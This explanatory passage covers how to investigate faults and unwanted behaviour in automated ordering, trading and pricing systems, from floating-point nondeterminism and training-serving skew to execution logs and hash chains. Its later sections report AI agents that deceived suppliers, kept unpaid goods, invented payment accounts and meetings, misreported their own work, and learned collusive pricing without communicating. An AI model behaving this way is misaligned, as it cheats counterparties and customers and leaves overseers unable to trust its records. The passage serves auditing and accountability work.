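Knight's own books recorded the divergence as it happened. When an execution matched no unfilled customer order, Knight's systems put the resulting position in a holding account, and senior staff saw that account swell when the market opened. But the account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. If someone had grouped the unmatched executions by the server that sent the orders, the early ones should all have traced back to one machine. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, would then have confirmed the fault, because the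 program on that machine would have had a different checksum from those on the other seven. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay 12 million dollars to settle the case, which was the agency's first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

Someone who read only the new code before the market opened could have learned very little of this. The new code worked on seven servers. The counter was missing from the old code, and no code recorded the missed installation. A careful reader might have asked what the flag used to do, since reusing a flag is safe only when no working copy of the old function remains anywhere. That question would have revealed the risk, but somebody had to look at the eighth server to confirm it. In Creel's terms, this was a failure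 of run transparency.

Reusing an old flag was also a design fault. If Knight had used a new one, the eighth server would probably have failed to recognise the orders, which would have upset some customers but avoided the 460-million-dollar loss.

### When the same model and input give different outputs

An investigator may rerun a decision with matching checksums, the right weights file and the exact input, and still get a different answer. The difference may come from rounding, so it doesn't prove that the model is erratic.

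Computers store most numbers in binary with a fixed number of digits. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as a third never ends in decimal, so the computer keeps the nearest number it can store. It rounds again after each addition, and the result can therefore depend on which numbers it adds first. In the standard 64-bit format:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

If a lender's rule is "approve if the score is above 0.6", the software approves the loan when it adds the numbers in the first order and refuses it when it adds them in the second. The correct score is exactly 0.6, so the approval breaks the rule, but nobody would find a mistake by reading the rule or the formula.

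Neural networks add long lists of numbers, often in formats that keep few digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example with only eight numbers, whose true total is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

The post's main experiment used a large language model, Qwen3-235B. Such a model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token partly at random. At "temperature zero" it always picks the most likely token, so the same question should always get the same reply. The researchers asked the model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102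 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so once replies differ, they tend to diverge further.

The post traces the variation to batch size, the number of users' requests a server handles together, which depends on how busy the server is. Many engineers had blamed the thousands of cores in a graphics processor (GPU), which finish their work in an unpredictable order, but in the post's test, one matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on the same GPU gave results that agreed to the last bit. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, one core might add a list of 1,000 numbers. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so four of them might add 250 numbers each and then combine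 the totals. The number of other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in a reply, though their content doesn't leak into it.

The fix was to write kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved version.

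Most rounding differences have no visible effect. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that at temperature zero the output changes only when the accumulated error is large enough to close the gap between the two most likely tokens. A long essay contains many points where that gap is small, while a yes-or-no decision may contain none. The evidence on short answers fits this. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues found that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5 per cent). In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), an audit of bias in models that answer multiple-choice questions, rerunning the questions in shuffled order changed 0.52 per cent of 1.19 million decisions. Changing the batch size altered at most 3 per cent of one small model's choices. Swapping the order of the answer options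 flipped 38 to 73 per cent, so an investigator who finds unstable answers should check the wording of the request before attributing the instability to rounding.

Suzuki (2026) reports the cleanest test of batching in a decision task in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. He had a model judge whether documents for blood glucose meters met particular requirements, and sent 70 requests to one server from eight senders at once. With batch invariance switched off, the full output varied for 58 of the 70 requests, and the label, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", varied for five. With it switched on and nothing else changed, every output was identical, and the run took 18 per cent longer. Suzuki works for the company that built the system, and nobody outside it has reproduced his results.

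He also sent the 70 requests repeatedly to 14 commercial services, and 12 of the services changed at least one label over two days. Ordinary random choice may explain much of this variation, because eight services rejected the temperature-zero setting and four more ignored it. A customer who sees only the replies cannot separate the effect of random choice from that of batching, and Suzuki doesn't try to.

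*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier findings that GPU count, GPU type and number format, like batch size, change outputs at temperature zero, so they need to be held fixed too. When Suzuki moved his system to a different model of GPU, 30 of 650 labels changed on identical requests. A second machine with the same new GPU model reproduced the new results exactly, which shows that the change of GPU model, not chance, caused the difference.

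Making decisions repeatable therefore slows the software, though estimates of how much differ. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels can cut the amount of work a server gets through by up to 74 per cent. Xin and colleagues add that such kernels are not sufficient, because the serving software still picks among kernels according to the load. In their tests, the built-in modes that remove this choice took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) and *LLM-42* (2026) keep the standard kernels. The first fixes the size and shape of every batch, and the second checks the fast result afterwards and redoes it if it does not match the repeatable one. All these figures come from people measuring their own systems, but they suggest that the loss of performance is shrinking.

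If the ordering program returns 500 crates on one run and 510 on the next, both orders may be within the rules, so the difference alone does not establish a divergence. A rounding effect typically appears as a handful of different results from repeated runs on one recorded input, mostly in cases near a threshold. To confirm it, the investigator runs the case alone many times, then in batches of several sizes, and then with the batch size or the order of addition fixed. If the results vary only when the batch size changes, rounding is the cause. The wholesaler's small model handles one restocking at a time on one computer and should return the same quantity every time. If it doesn't, she should look for an explanation other than rounding.

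### Faults in serving a sound model

People can dismiss real faults as rounding errors. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers, and these complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the worse answers to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

One fault resembles that of Knight's eighth server. From 5 August, 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

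Another fault made models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third involved a routine that quickly finds the most likely next tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made this routine return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The bug's appearance could also depend on which operations ran before the routine or whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and engineers removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Knight had similarly moved a counter without checking what still relied on it.

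Anthropic admits that its standard tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Complaints that cluster by server, hardware type or installation date are a better clue than average quality. To confirm a fault, engineers can send the same request by each route and compare the results. For the compiler bug, engineers ran the suspect routine on an ordinary processor, where it gave correct results.

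### Inputs computed in two ways

The code, weights and hardware can all be right while the numbers that reach the model are wrong. Developers often write one program to prepare historical data for training and another to prepare live data, and the two may calculate the same quantity differently. Suppose the wholesaler's model takes average daily sales over seven days as an input. The training program averages the last seven complete days. The live program runs at nine in the morning and counts today as one of the seven. If the warehouse sells 100 crates a day and has sold two so far today, the live program produces (6 × 100 + 2) / 7 = 86 instead of 100, and the model responds to a fall in sales that hasn't happened.

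Engineers call this training-serving skew. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide from Google, lists it among the pitfalls to address. *Training-Serving Skew*, a copy of Google's advice on the subject, gives three causes: differences in how the training and serving programs handle data, changes in the data after training, and feedback between the model and the system around it. Only the first is a fault of the kind this section covers. The second, drift, comes under learning. Google's engineers had seen skew harm their own live systems. They recommend saving the inputs that the model receives in use and training on those, so that the inputs don't have to be calculated again for training.

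Saved inputs also make the fault easy to confirm. Almeida, on the engineering blog of the bank Nubank, says that a team needs a log of the inputs to every live run and a program that can generate training data for any dates on demand. The team can then compare the two line by line. In the wholesaler's case, the log shows 86 where the training program gives 100, and the gap shrinks for decisions later in the day. The team can run the model on both numbers to see how much the difference changed the order. The comparison must use the data as they stood at the time, because if someone has since corrected last Tuesday's sales, the figures will differ even if neither program is at fault.

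An order that is too small breaks none of the wholesaler's three rules, so the mismatch in this example leads to a bad decision but not a divergence. A mix-up of units could easily cause a divergence. If the training data count stock in crates and the live program counts it in pallets, the model will treat twelve full pallets as twelve crates, and without a price check it may order far more than 10,000 euros' worth of beer.

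Sometimes a system runs on the wrong data. In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight used test data in a weekend test of its recovery systems. The following Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using those data to generate automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight added a check of the test data to a checklist, but the SEC found that it still had no mechanism for testing whether its systems were relying on stale data. A record of when each input was created would expose this fault, because an investigator could see that the prices were older than the quotes.

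### One decision, two orders

Even with correct inputs and a sensible quantity, the ordering program can buy the same crates twice, as it did when the supplier's server was slow to confirm. If no confirmation arrives, the program can't distinguish a lost order from an accepted order whose confirmation is late or lost. It must resend a lost order or the warehouse will run short, but resending an accepted one buys the beer twice. Waiting longer before resending makes duplicate purchases rarer but can't rule them out.

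The fault appears in the supplier's records as two orders with the same contents, separated by the time the program waits before retrying. To confirm the cause, a programmer connects the ordering program to a dummy supplier that accepts orders but doesn't confirm them, then counts the orders that arrive.

The usual remedy is a unique request key, which programmers also call an idempotency key. It works like this:

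1. Before the first attempt, the program creates a key, such as a long random number, and saves it with the approval and the order.
2. It sends the same key with every attempt.
3. If the supplier's server has not seen the key before, it stores the key and creates the order in one indivisible step.
4. If it has seen the key, it creates nothing and returns the original confirmation.

A program that makes a new key for each attempt at the same order gets no protection against duplicates. If the supplier's server looks up the key in one step and stores it in another, it can accept two copies of an order that arrive together. And if the server deletes old keys every night, it will treat a retry the next morning as a new order.

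A learned model can also cause duplicate orders when the program retries. Some programs calculate the key from the order's contents, assuming that identical orders are duplicates. If the retry calls the model again and stock levels have changed, the model may return 510 crates instead of 500. The new quantity produces a different key, so the supplier accepts both orders. The program should resend the saved order without calling the model again. The key should be tied to the approval, because the wholesaler's third rule allows one order for each approval. A supplier that receives a known key with a different quantity should refuse the order and report an error.

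Keys also require the supplier's support. Without it, the program can check the supplier's list of recent orders before it tries again, though an order that hasn't reached the supplier yet won't be on the list.

The market access rule that Knight broke requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, including orders that appear to be duplicates. But request keys alone would not have stopped Knight's erroneous orders, because Power Peg was creating new child orders, each of which could have carried its own valid key, rather than resending one whose confirmation had gone missing. Stopping them required a count of the shares already traded for each customer, which Power Peg had lost in 2005.

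## Divergence that comes from learning

A model may place an order that nobody wanted because its training led it to do so. An investigator can then rule out every ordinary software fault: the checksums match, the inputs are correct, a rerun gives the same quantity, and the supplier received the order only once.

Training improves a model's score on a measure that people choose, called the training objective, and it is easy to leave something out of it. Suppose the warehouse will sell either 400 or 600 crates of beer next week, with equal probability. A crate costs 9 euros and sells for 12, and unsold crates spoil. The programmer trains the model to minimise lost sales and forgets about spoilage. The model learns to order 600 crates, which is always enough to meet demand. On average, 100 of those crates spoil, at a cost of 900 euros. Ordering 400 would have lost an average of 100 sales, or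 300 euros of profit.

The order for 600 crates costs 5,400 euros and breaks none of the wholesaler's three rules, so it isn't a divergence.

A programmer can find this omission by reading the training code, where the objective is often only a few lines long. Reading the code would not have helped in the best-known experiments on learned pricing, because their objective was profit, which is what most firms would have asked for.

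### Learning to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which a learning program set the price for each of two firms. In every round, both programs simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, and a formula for customer demand determined the sales. Each program stored only the two prices from the previous round. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from after each pair, so each program had to learn a table of 3,375 numbers. Each number was an estimate of the current and future profit from charging a certain price after a certain pair.

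The method is called Q-learning. After each round, the program updates one number in the table:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value available next round)

The learning rate α controls how far one round's experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, controls how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimated value. Sometimes it tries a random price instead, though less often as the session goes on.

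This program contains no instruction to collude. The two programs could not exchange messages, and they started with no knowledge of the market. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured profits on a scale from 0 (competition) to 100 per cent (monopoly). Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, average profits were between 70 and 90 per cent on this scale.

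High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might just have learned badly. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that similar programs held back output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory and so could not respond to a rival's price cut. Calvano and colleagues therefore used a stricter definition from the economist Joseph Harrington, which requires a scheme of reward and punishment that gives firms a reason to keep prices up. They found such a scheme. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a limited time, and then both gradually raised their prices back to the old level.

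An invented example shows why this works. Two sellers each earn 100 euros a week when both charge a high price, and 60 when both charge a low one. A seller who undercuts the other earns 140 for one week, but the other then charges the low price for two weeks, so both earn 60 a week. The undercutter gains 40 euros in the first week and loses 40 in each of the next two. With δ at 0.9, those losses count as 36 + 32.4 = 68.4 euros, so undercutting doesn't pay. With δ at 0.35, they count as only 14 + 4.9 = 18.9 euros, so undercutting pays.

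The learning programs behaved similarly. When δ fell to 0.35, their profit gain dropped from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent, and the limited choice of prices could account for most of what remained. At the settings the economists examined most closely, each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's in about half the sessions. On average, a program could have gained only 0.2 per cent by switching to its best reply.

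Checking for identical prices would often miss such behaviour. Only about 28 per cent of those sessions ended with both firms charging the same constant price. In the others, the firms settled on two different prices or kept cycling through several.

### How much depends on the simulation

Critics can object that these results depend on the settings, and some of the evidence for this is in the paper itself. With the learning and experimentation rates in the middle of their ranges, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average before their strategies settled. At one price change a day, that would take more than 2,300 years, and at one a minute, about 19 months. Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose a slow method and call the time scale an open issue, though they add that prices start to rise much earlier. The programs could also see the rival's last price perfectly. *Institutional AI*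 (2026) similarly describes the stability of learned high prices in this literature as dependent on timing and on what firms can observe.

As δ falls below 0.35, the profit gain rises slightly, although in theory it should keep shrinking because future punishment matters less. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower δ also disrupts learning by speeding up updates to the table. If so, part of the high pricing at those settings comes from poor learning rather than collusion.

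The experiment shows that a profit objective can be enough to produce collusive pricing. Adding competitors weakened the effect, though it remained substantial with three or four firms. The experiment doesn't show how often shops' pricing software colludes, and the paper describes its conclusions as tentative.

Financial markets provide a second test. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators with private information about an asset's value. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as an endlessly repeated version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game. A speculator who buys heavily pushes the price up and reveals some of what she knows. The speculators would earn more in total if they all traded a little less, but each would be tempted to trade more than the rest.

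Dou, Goldstein and Ji replaced these speculators with Q-learning programs, which again earned more than they would have under competition. In one of the two mechanisms they identify, an unusual price movement triggers a return to aggressive trading, much like the punishments in the pricing experiment. This mechanism arises when many investors do not respond to information and there is little random trading. Random trades would hide the price movement.

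The other mechanism is a bias in learning called over-pruning, which doesn't require punishment. Suppose an aggressive order earns 300 euros half the time and loses 200 the other half, for an average gain of 50, while a cautious order always earns 30. The program's estimates of both values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and we ignore future profits. If the first aggressive order loses, its estimated value falls to −20, while one cautious order raises the other estimate to +3. The program then chooses the cautious order and tries the aggressive one again only when it happens to experiment, which it does less and less often. If the first aggressive order had won, the program would have kept choosing it, and later losses would have corrected the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and several programs can all end up cautious without responding to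 one another.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He counts 322 uses of it and its variants in the Wharton paper's 44 pages, although the abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent", and he asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. For the price-triggered trading, this is mostly a dispute about vocabulary, since economists commonly apply the word to any scheme of reward and punishment that keeps profits high. His objection is stronger for over-pruning, where traders earn more because they all learned too little from a few bad results. By Calvano and colleagues' standard, that is closer to a mistake than to collusion.

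Whether a transaction counts as a divergence depends on how the firm's specification is worded. None of these programs would have violated a ban on agreements with competitors, but the pricing programs would have repeatedly violated a ban on setting prices to punish a rival's price cut. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, so a firm that copies its rules from the law may fail to prohibit such punishment.

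Language models weaken the objection about time because they come already trained on a vast amount of text, including a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices in a simulated market and quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Harmless-looking differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went, an effect a reviewer could fail to foresee even after reading the instructions in full.

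*Institutional AI* describes a related experiment from 2024, in which firms run by language models decided how much of several products to sell. The firms divided the market by specialising in certain products, without sending each other any messages. The paper also cites work from 2026 on "vertical" collusion, in which online platforms and their sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents, leaving customers worse off without any agreement between platform and sellers.

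### Inputs unlike the training data

Two pricing programs that learn at the same time never face a stable market, because each keeps changing its behaviour as the other learns. Most models have a simpler version of this problem, because the world keeps changing after their training ends.

Suppose the wholesaler's model has learned the following formula for a weekly order of beer, where T is the temperature forecast in degrees Celsius:

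crates = 300 + 100 · max(0, T − 24)

No week in the training data was hotter than 28 degrees. At 28 degrees the formula gives 700 crates for 6,300 euros, which was always a sensible order. Then the forecast for the first hot week of June is 34 degrees, and the formula gives 1,300 crates for 11,700 euros, which is over the limit. This is the forbidden order from the earlier example, but here nobody has retrained the model.

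The formula extends the same straight line beyond the hottest week in the data. A network of ReLU units generally does something similar, because far enough from its training data there are no more kinks to change the slope. At 34 degrees people might buy even more beer, or they might stay at home. The training data contain no evidence either way, so the figure of 1,300 crates is a guess, though it looks like any other output.

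In other cases the inputs look ordinary, but the right answer has changed. At 26 degrees the formula gives 500 crates, and the warehouse used to sell them all. Then a supermarket opens nearby, and sales at that temperature fall to 350. If the model's inputs don't reflect the supermarket, the model will keep ordering 500. A price check that would stop the heatwave order would pass this one, because it costs only 4,500 euros. Staff would have to notice that too much beer is left over week after week, perhaps with the help of statistical tests for drift.

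*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* calls both kinds of mismatch dataset shift and illustrates its causes with hospital examples in which neither the model nor its code changes. A hospital replaces its record-keeping software, and the same information reaches the model in a different format. A poor neighbourhood grows richer, so the patients have different illnesses. A celebrity receives a rare diagnosis, and worried people who would not otherwise have seen a doctor come in for tests, although the disease itself has not changed.

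The ordering program can also cause drift itself. If the model orders 300 crates when customers wanted 500, the warehouse sells 300, and that figure enters the sales records. A programmer who retrains the model on those records fits it to a demand of 300. The wholesaler can reduce the problem by recording which weeks the beer ran out, so that the training program doesn't count sales in those weeks as total demand.

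### What an update changes

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. Staff can do this when they notice a problem, on a schedule with constant monitoring in between, or continuously, by feeding new data back into the model. Each update replaces the parameters but can leave the surrounding code unchanged.

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that updating a system adds another kind of opacity. Update opacity occurs when even experts who inspect the system cannot tell why two versions give different outputs for the same input. For example, the old model might order 500 crates and the new one 650, given the same stock, prices and forecast. Ordinary opacity, by contrast, concerns a single version at one moment.

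This matters because people learn how to work with a model they don't understand. After half a year, the warehouse manager may know that the model orders too little before public holidays and add 50 crates by hand. If an update fixes the model's holiday orders, her extra crates will make the total too large. Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which an update sharply reduced the accuracy of people and a model working together. Their accuracy recovered as people adjusted, but in a hospital the adjustment period could be dangerous.

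Updates can also have disproportionate effects. Training on the same examples in a different order can produce a substantially different model, and new data sometimes lowers accuracy overall or for the group that the model already served worst. If two warehouses start with identical models and retrain them on local sales, the same inputs may soon lead to different stock orders. The manager can't settle the disagreement by trusting the newer version, because it may be less accurate.

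One measure of this disruption is the compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct choices that the new model also gets right. Suppose the old model chose a good quantity in 900 of 1,000 test cases, and the new one does so in 930, including 850 of the original 900. The compatibility score is then 850/900, or about 94 per cent. The update has raised accuracy by three percentage points, but the model now gets 50 cases wrong where staff had good reason to trust it.

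One could object that this standard is unfair to models, since human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone. Hatherley replies that one can ask a person why her advice has changed, and that small updates to people's knowledge rarely alter their behaviour as drastically as small updates can alter a model's. He also makes the stronger point that a buyer who changes her habits affects one warehouse, whereas a model update can change every customer's orders overnight.

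Explanation tools don't help much here, because most describe only the current version. Developers can publish notes with each update that list changes in accuracy and training data, but the wholesaler won't learn from them why Tuesday's order grew by 150 crates. She can still keep the old weights and run both versions on the same recorded inputs before she switches, which would show her which orders change, though not why.

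### Agents that handle money

The ordering program leaves one number to its model, but a language-model agent leaves far more. The agent repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out, such as sending an email, changing a price or paying a bill. The agent's written code may contain no rule about most of what it does.

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

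The AI store lost money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost. Those sales defeated the store's purpose, but the quoted instructions set a goal for the business and did not forbid selling a particular item at a loss. The sales were therefore bad trades rather than divergences as defined here.

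A fault with payments is easier to classify. Anthropic reported that, for a time, the agent told customers to send money to a made-up account on the payment app Venmo. A shop needs its customers' payments to reach its own account, so any payment that failed to arrive for this reason was a required transaction that was missing. This could happen without a malfunction in the app or the code around the model. The language model produced a plausible account name, and nothing checked it against the real one. Fixing the payment address in written code would have prevented the error.

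The agent's account of its own conduct was also unreliable. Around 1 April it insisted that it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer, and it sent several alarmed messages to Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security that, according to Anthropic, never took place. The agent uses such notes as its memory, and an investigator could easily mistake them for a log of events.

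In the project's second phase, Anthropic gave the agent software for keeping track of customers and opened a second shop in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. The Decoder credits newer models and better tools, but because both changed, it is unclear from the results how much each contributed. People could still manipulate the agent. Futurism reports that a similar agent in a newsroom bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

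Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the business, which lets it give different models the same job. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the original test, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had some runs that failed. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders they had placed. The failures did not cluster around the point where a model's working memory filled up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the cause.

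The current test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. It gives an agent 500 dollars and one simulated year, with suppliers who may overcharge or go out of business. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of 15,515 dollars. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about 63,000 dollars, roughly four times as much.

The instructions tell the agent, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance", and the agents' conduct largely fits that objective. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms already agreed. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged 14,428 dollars, kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments, so a supplier whose system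 sent an order twice because of a retry fault would not learn of the fault from such a customer.

Behavior can also change a lot between successive models from one company. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model colluded less than earlier models and did not deceive as they had. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the deception had returned.

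| Claude model | Price cartels | Deception of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Yes, but less than before | None found |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Yes, including 9 of 12 runs in other simulations | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | None found | Yes |

A business that switched from one of these models to the next might change only the model's name in its code. Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessor, so an owner who looked only at the bank balance would have thought the better-behaved model was worse. These results come from a small number of runs with simulated suppliers, and a model might treat real suppliers differently.

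Andon Labs has also tried real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, deciding what to stock, what to charge and where to buy. In April 2026 the company opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, which had a budget of 100,000 dollars and a credit card. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna wrote an attendance policy for its human staff and then lost track of it. One employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts by the time Luna recommended dismissal, which it did after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the policy.

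In July another employee reported a half-hour delay, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged this as "no issue", so anyone who searched its log for late openings would have missed it. To find it, they would need a record that Luna did not write, such as the time someone switched off the burglar alarm.

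## Recording what the system did

Investigating a transaction requires evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of what happened. An execution record provides this evidence by storing the inputs, versions, decisions and effects behind each transaction. The system has to write the record as the transaction happens, before anyone corrects or overwrites the data.

The table below shows a complete entry for the wholesaler's order from the British supplier, which passed a price check that ignored the currency. For each field, the right-hand column gives the question that nobody could answer from the entry if that field were missing.

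| Field | Entry for this order | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 4127; 2 June, 09:00:04 | What happened before and after this order? |
| Approval | A-881: cider from this supplier | Did staff approve the order, and had an earlier order used the approval? |
| Model's input | Stock 40 crates; average daily sales 85; forecast 27 °C | Did the model respond badly, or did it receive wrong data? |
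| Versions | Checksums of the code and the weights file | Which program and which model produced the order? |
| Seed and settings | No random choice; one request at a time | Could chance or rounding explain a different result on a rerun? |
| Outside responses | Supplier's quote: 19 pounds a crate | Did the supplier quote this price, or did the code get it wrong? |
| Model's output | 500 crates | Did the model choose the quantity, or did the code around it? |
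| Rule checks | Supplier approved: pass. 9,500 ≤ 10,000: pass. Approval unused: pass | Did the price check pass the order, or did it never run? |
| Instruction sent | 500 crates, 9,500 pounds, request key 58c2 | Did the program change the order after checking it? |
| Confirmation | Supplier's order 20417: 500 crates, 9,500 pounds | Did the supplier accept the order, and on these terms? |

An entry for a language-model agent would also need the full prompt and the version of every tool the agent could call.

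The record must contain the input the model received, which may differ from what the firm's database holds. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An investigator who looked only at the original customer file could have found every name spelled correctly.

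Logged settings can also be wrong. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented financial tasks. The logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the program had never sent those models a temperature. The logs also left out the models' original answers and kept only the program's interpretation of them. When the program couldn't find a valid decision in an answer, it filled in the last label on its list, and these defaults look the same in the logs as decisions the model made. A record should therefore include the request as sent and the answer as received, along with the program's interpretation of them.

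Someone may have approved an order even if the approval log has been lost. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls such a case undecidable and treats the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

### Who writes the record

Language-model agents often misreport their own work, so Luna's log was not unusual. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The figure was lower for real work, but still worrying. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by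 Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37 per cent). Neither study involved payments, but it would be rash to assume that agents report payments more accurately.

The usual alternative is a log written by the harness, the ordinary code that calls the model and carries out its requests. Such a log can also have gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular harness, SWE-agent, that accepts one tool request per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness refused the reply and asked again, but saved neither the reply nor the refusal. Such refusals left gaps in the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Everything in those records was true, and they showed no sign that anything was missing.

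Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the clean ones. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered copies, but also 42 per cent of the clean ones. Panels of three human readers caught 37 per cent of the altered copies.

The remedy is to collect evidence where the effect occurs. For an order, this is the supplier's system; for a payment, the bank's; and for a database entry, the database's own list of changes. The confirmation in entry 4127 came from the supplier, but the ordering program copied it into the record, so the wholesaler should separately download the supplier's list of orders. Where no outside party keeps a list, the operating system can supply one. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that runs inside the operating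 system's core and observes an agent's network traffic and system calls without relying on the agent's log.

### Hash chains

A record is of little use if someone can edit it undetected after a dispute begins. The standard protection is a hash chain, which Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed in 1991 for time-stamping documents. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same result. In a chain, each entry's hash depends on its own contents and the previous entry's hash.

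A toy version is small enough to work by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of crates, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Entry | Crates | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 7 × 0 + 300 = 300 | 9 |
| 2 | 500 | 7 × 9 + 500 = 563 | 78 |
| 3 | 280 | 7 × 78 + 280 = 826 | 50 |

Suppose an employee wants entry 2 to show 400 crates.

1. She changes 500 to 400. The calculation now gives 463, which leaves 75, but the stored hash is 78.
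2. She replaces 78 with 75. Entry 3 now gives 7 × 75 + 280 = 805, which leaves 29, but its stored hash is 50.
3. She replaces 50 with 29, and the whole chain is consistent again.

She is caught only if someone outside her control wrote down the 50 beforehand. The wholesaler's accountant could receive the latest hash by email every evening. The accountant should also get the number of entries because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, every shortened version of a valid chain is also valid, so someone who deletes entry 3 leaves two entries that still verify.

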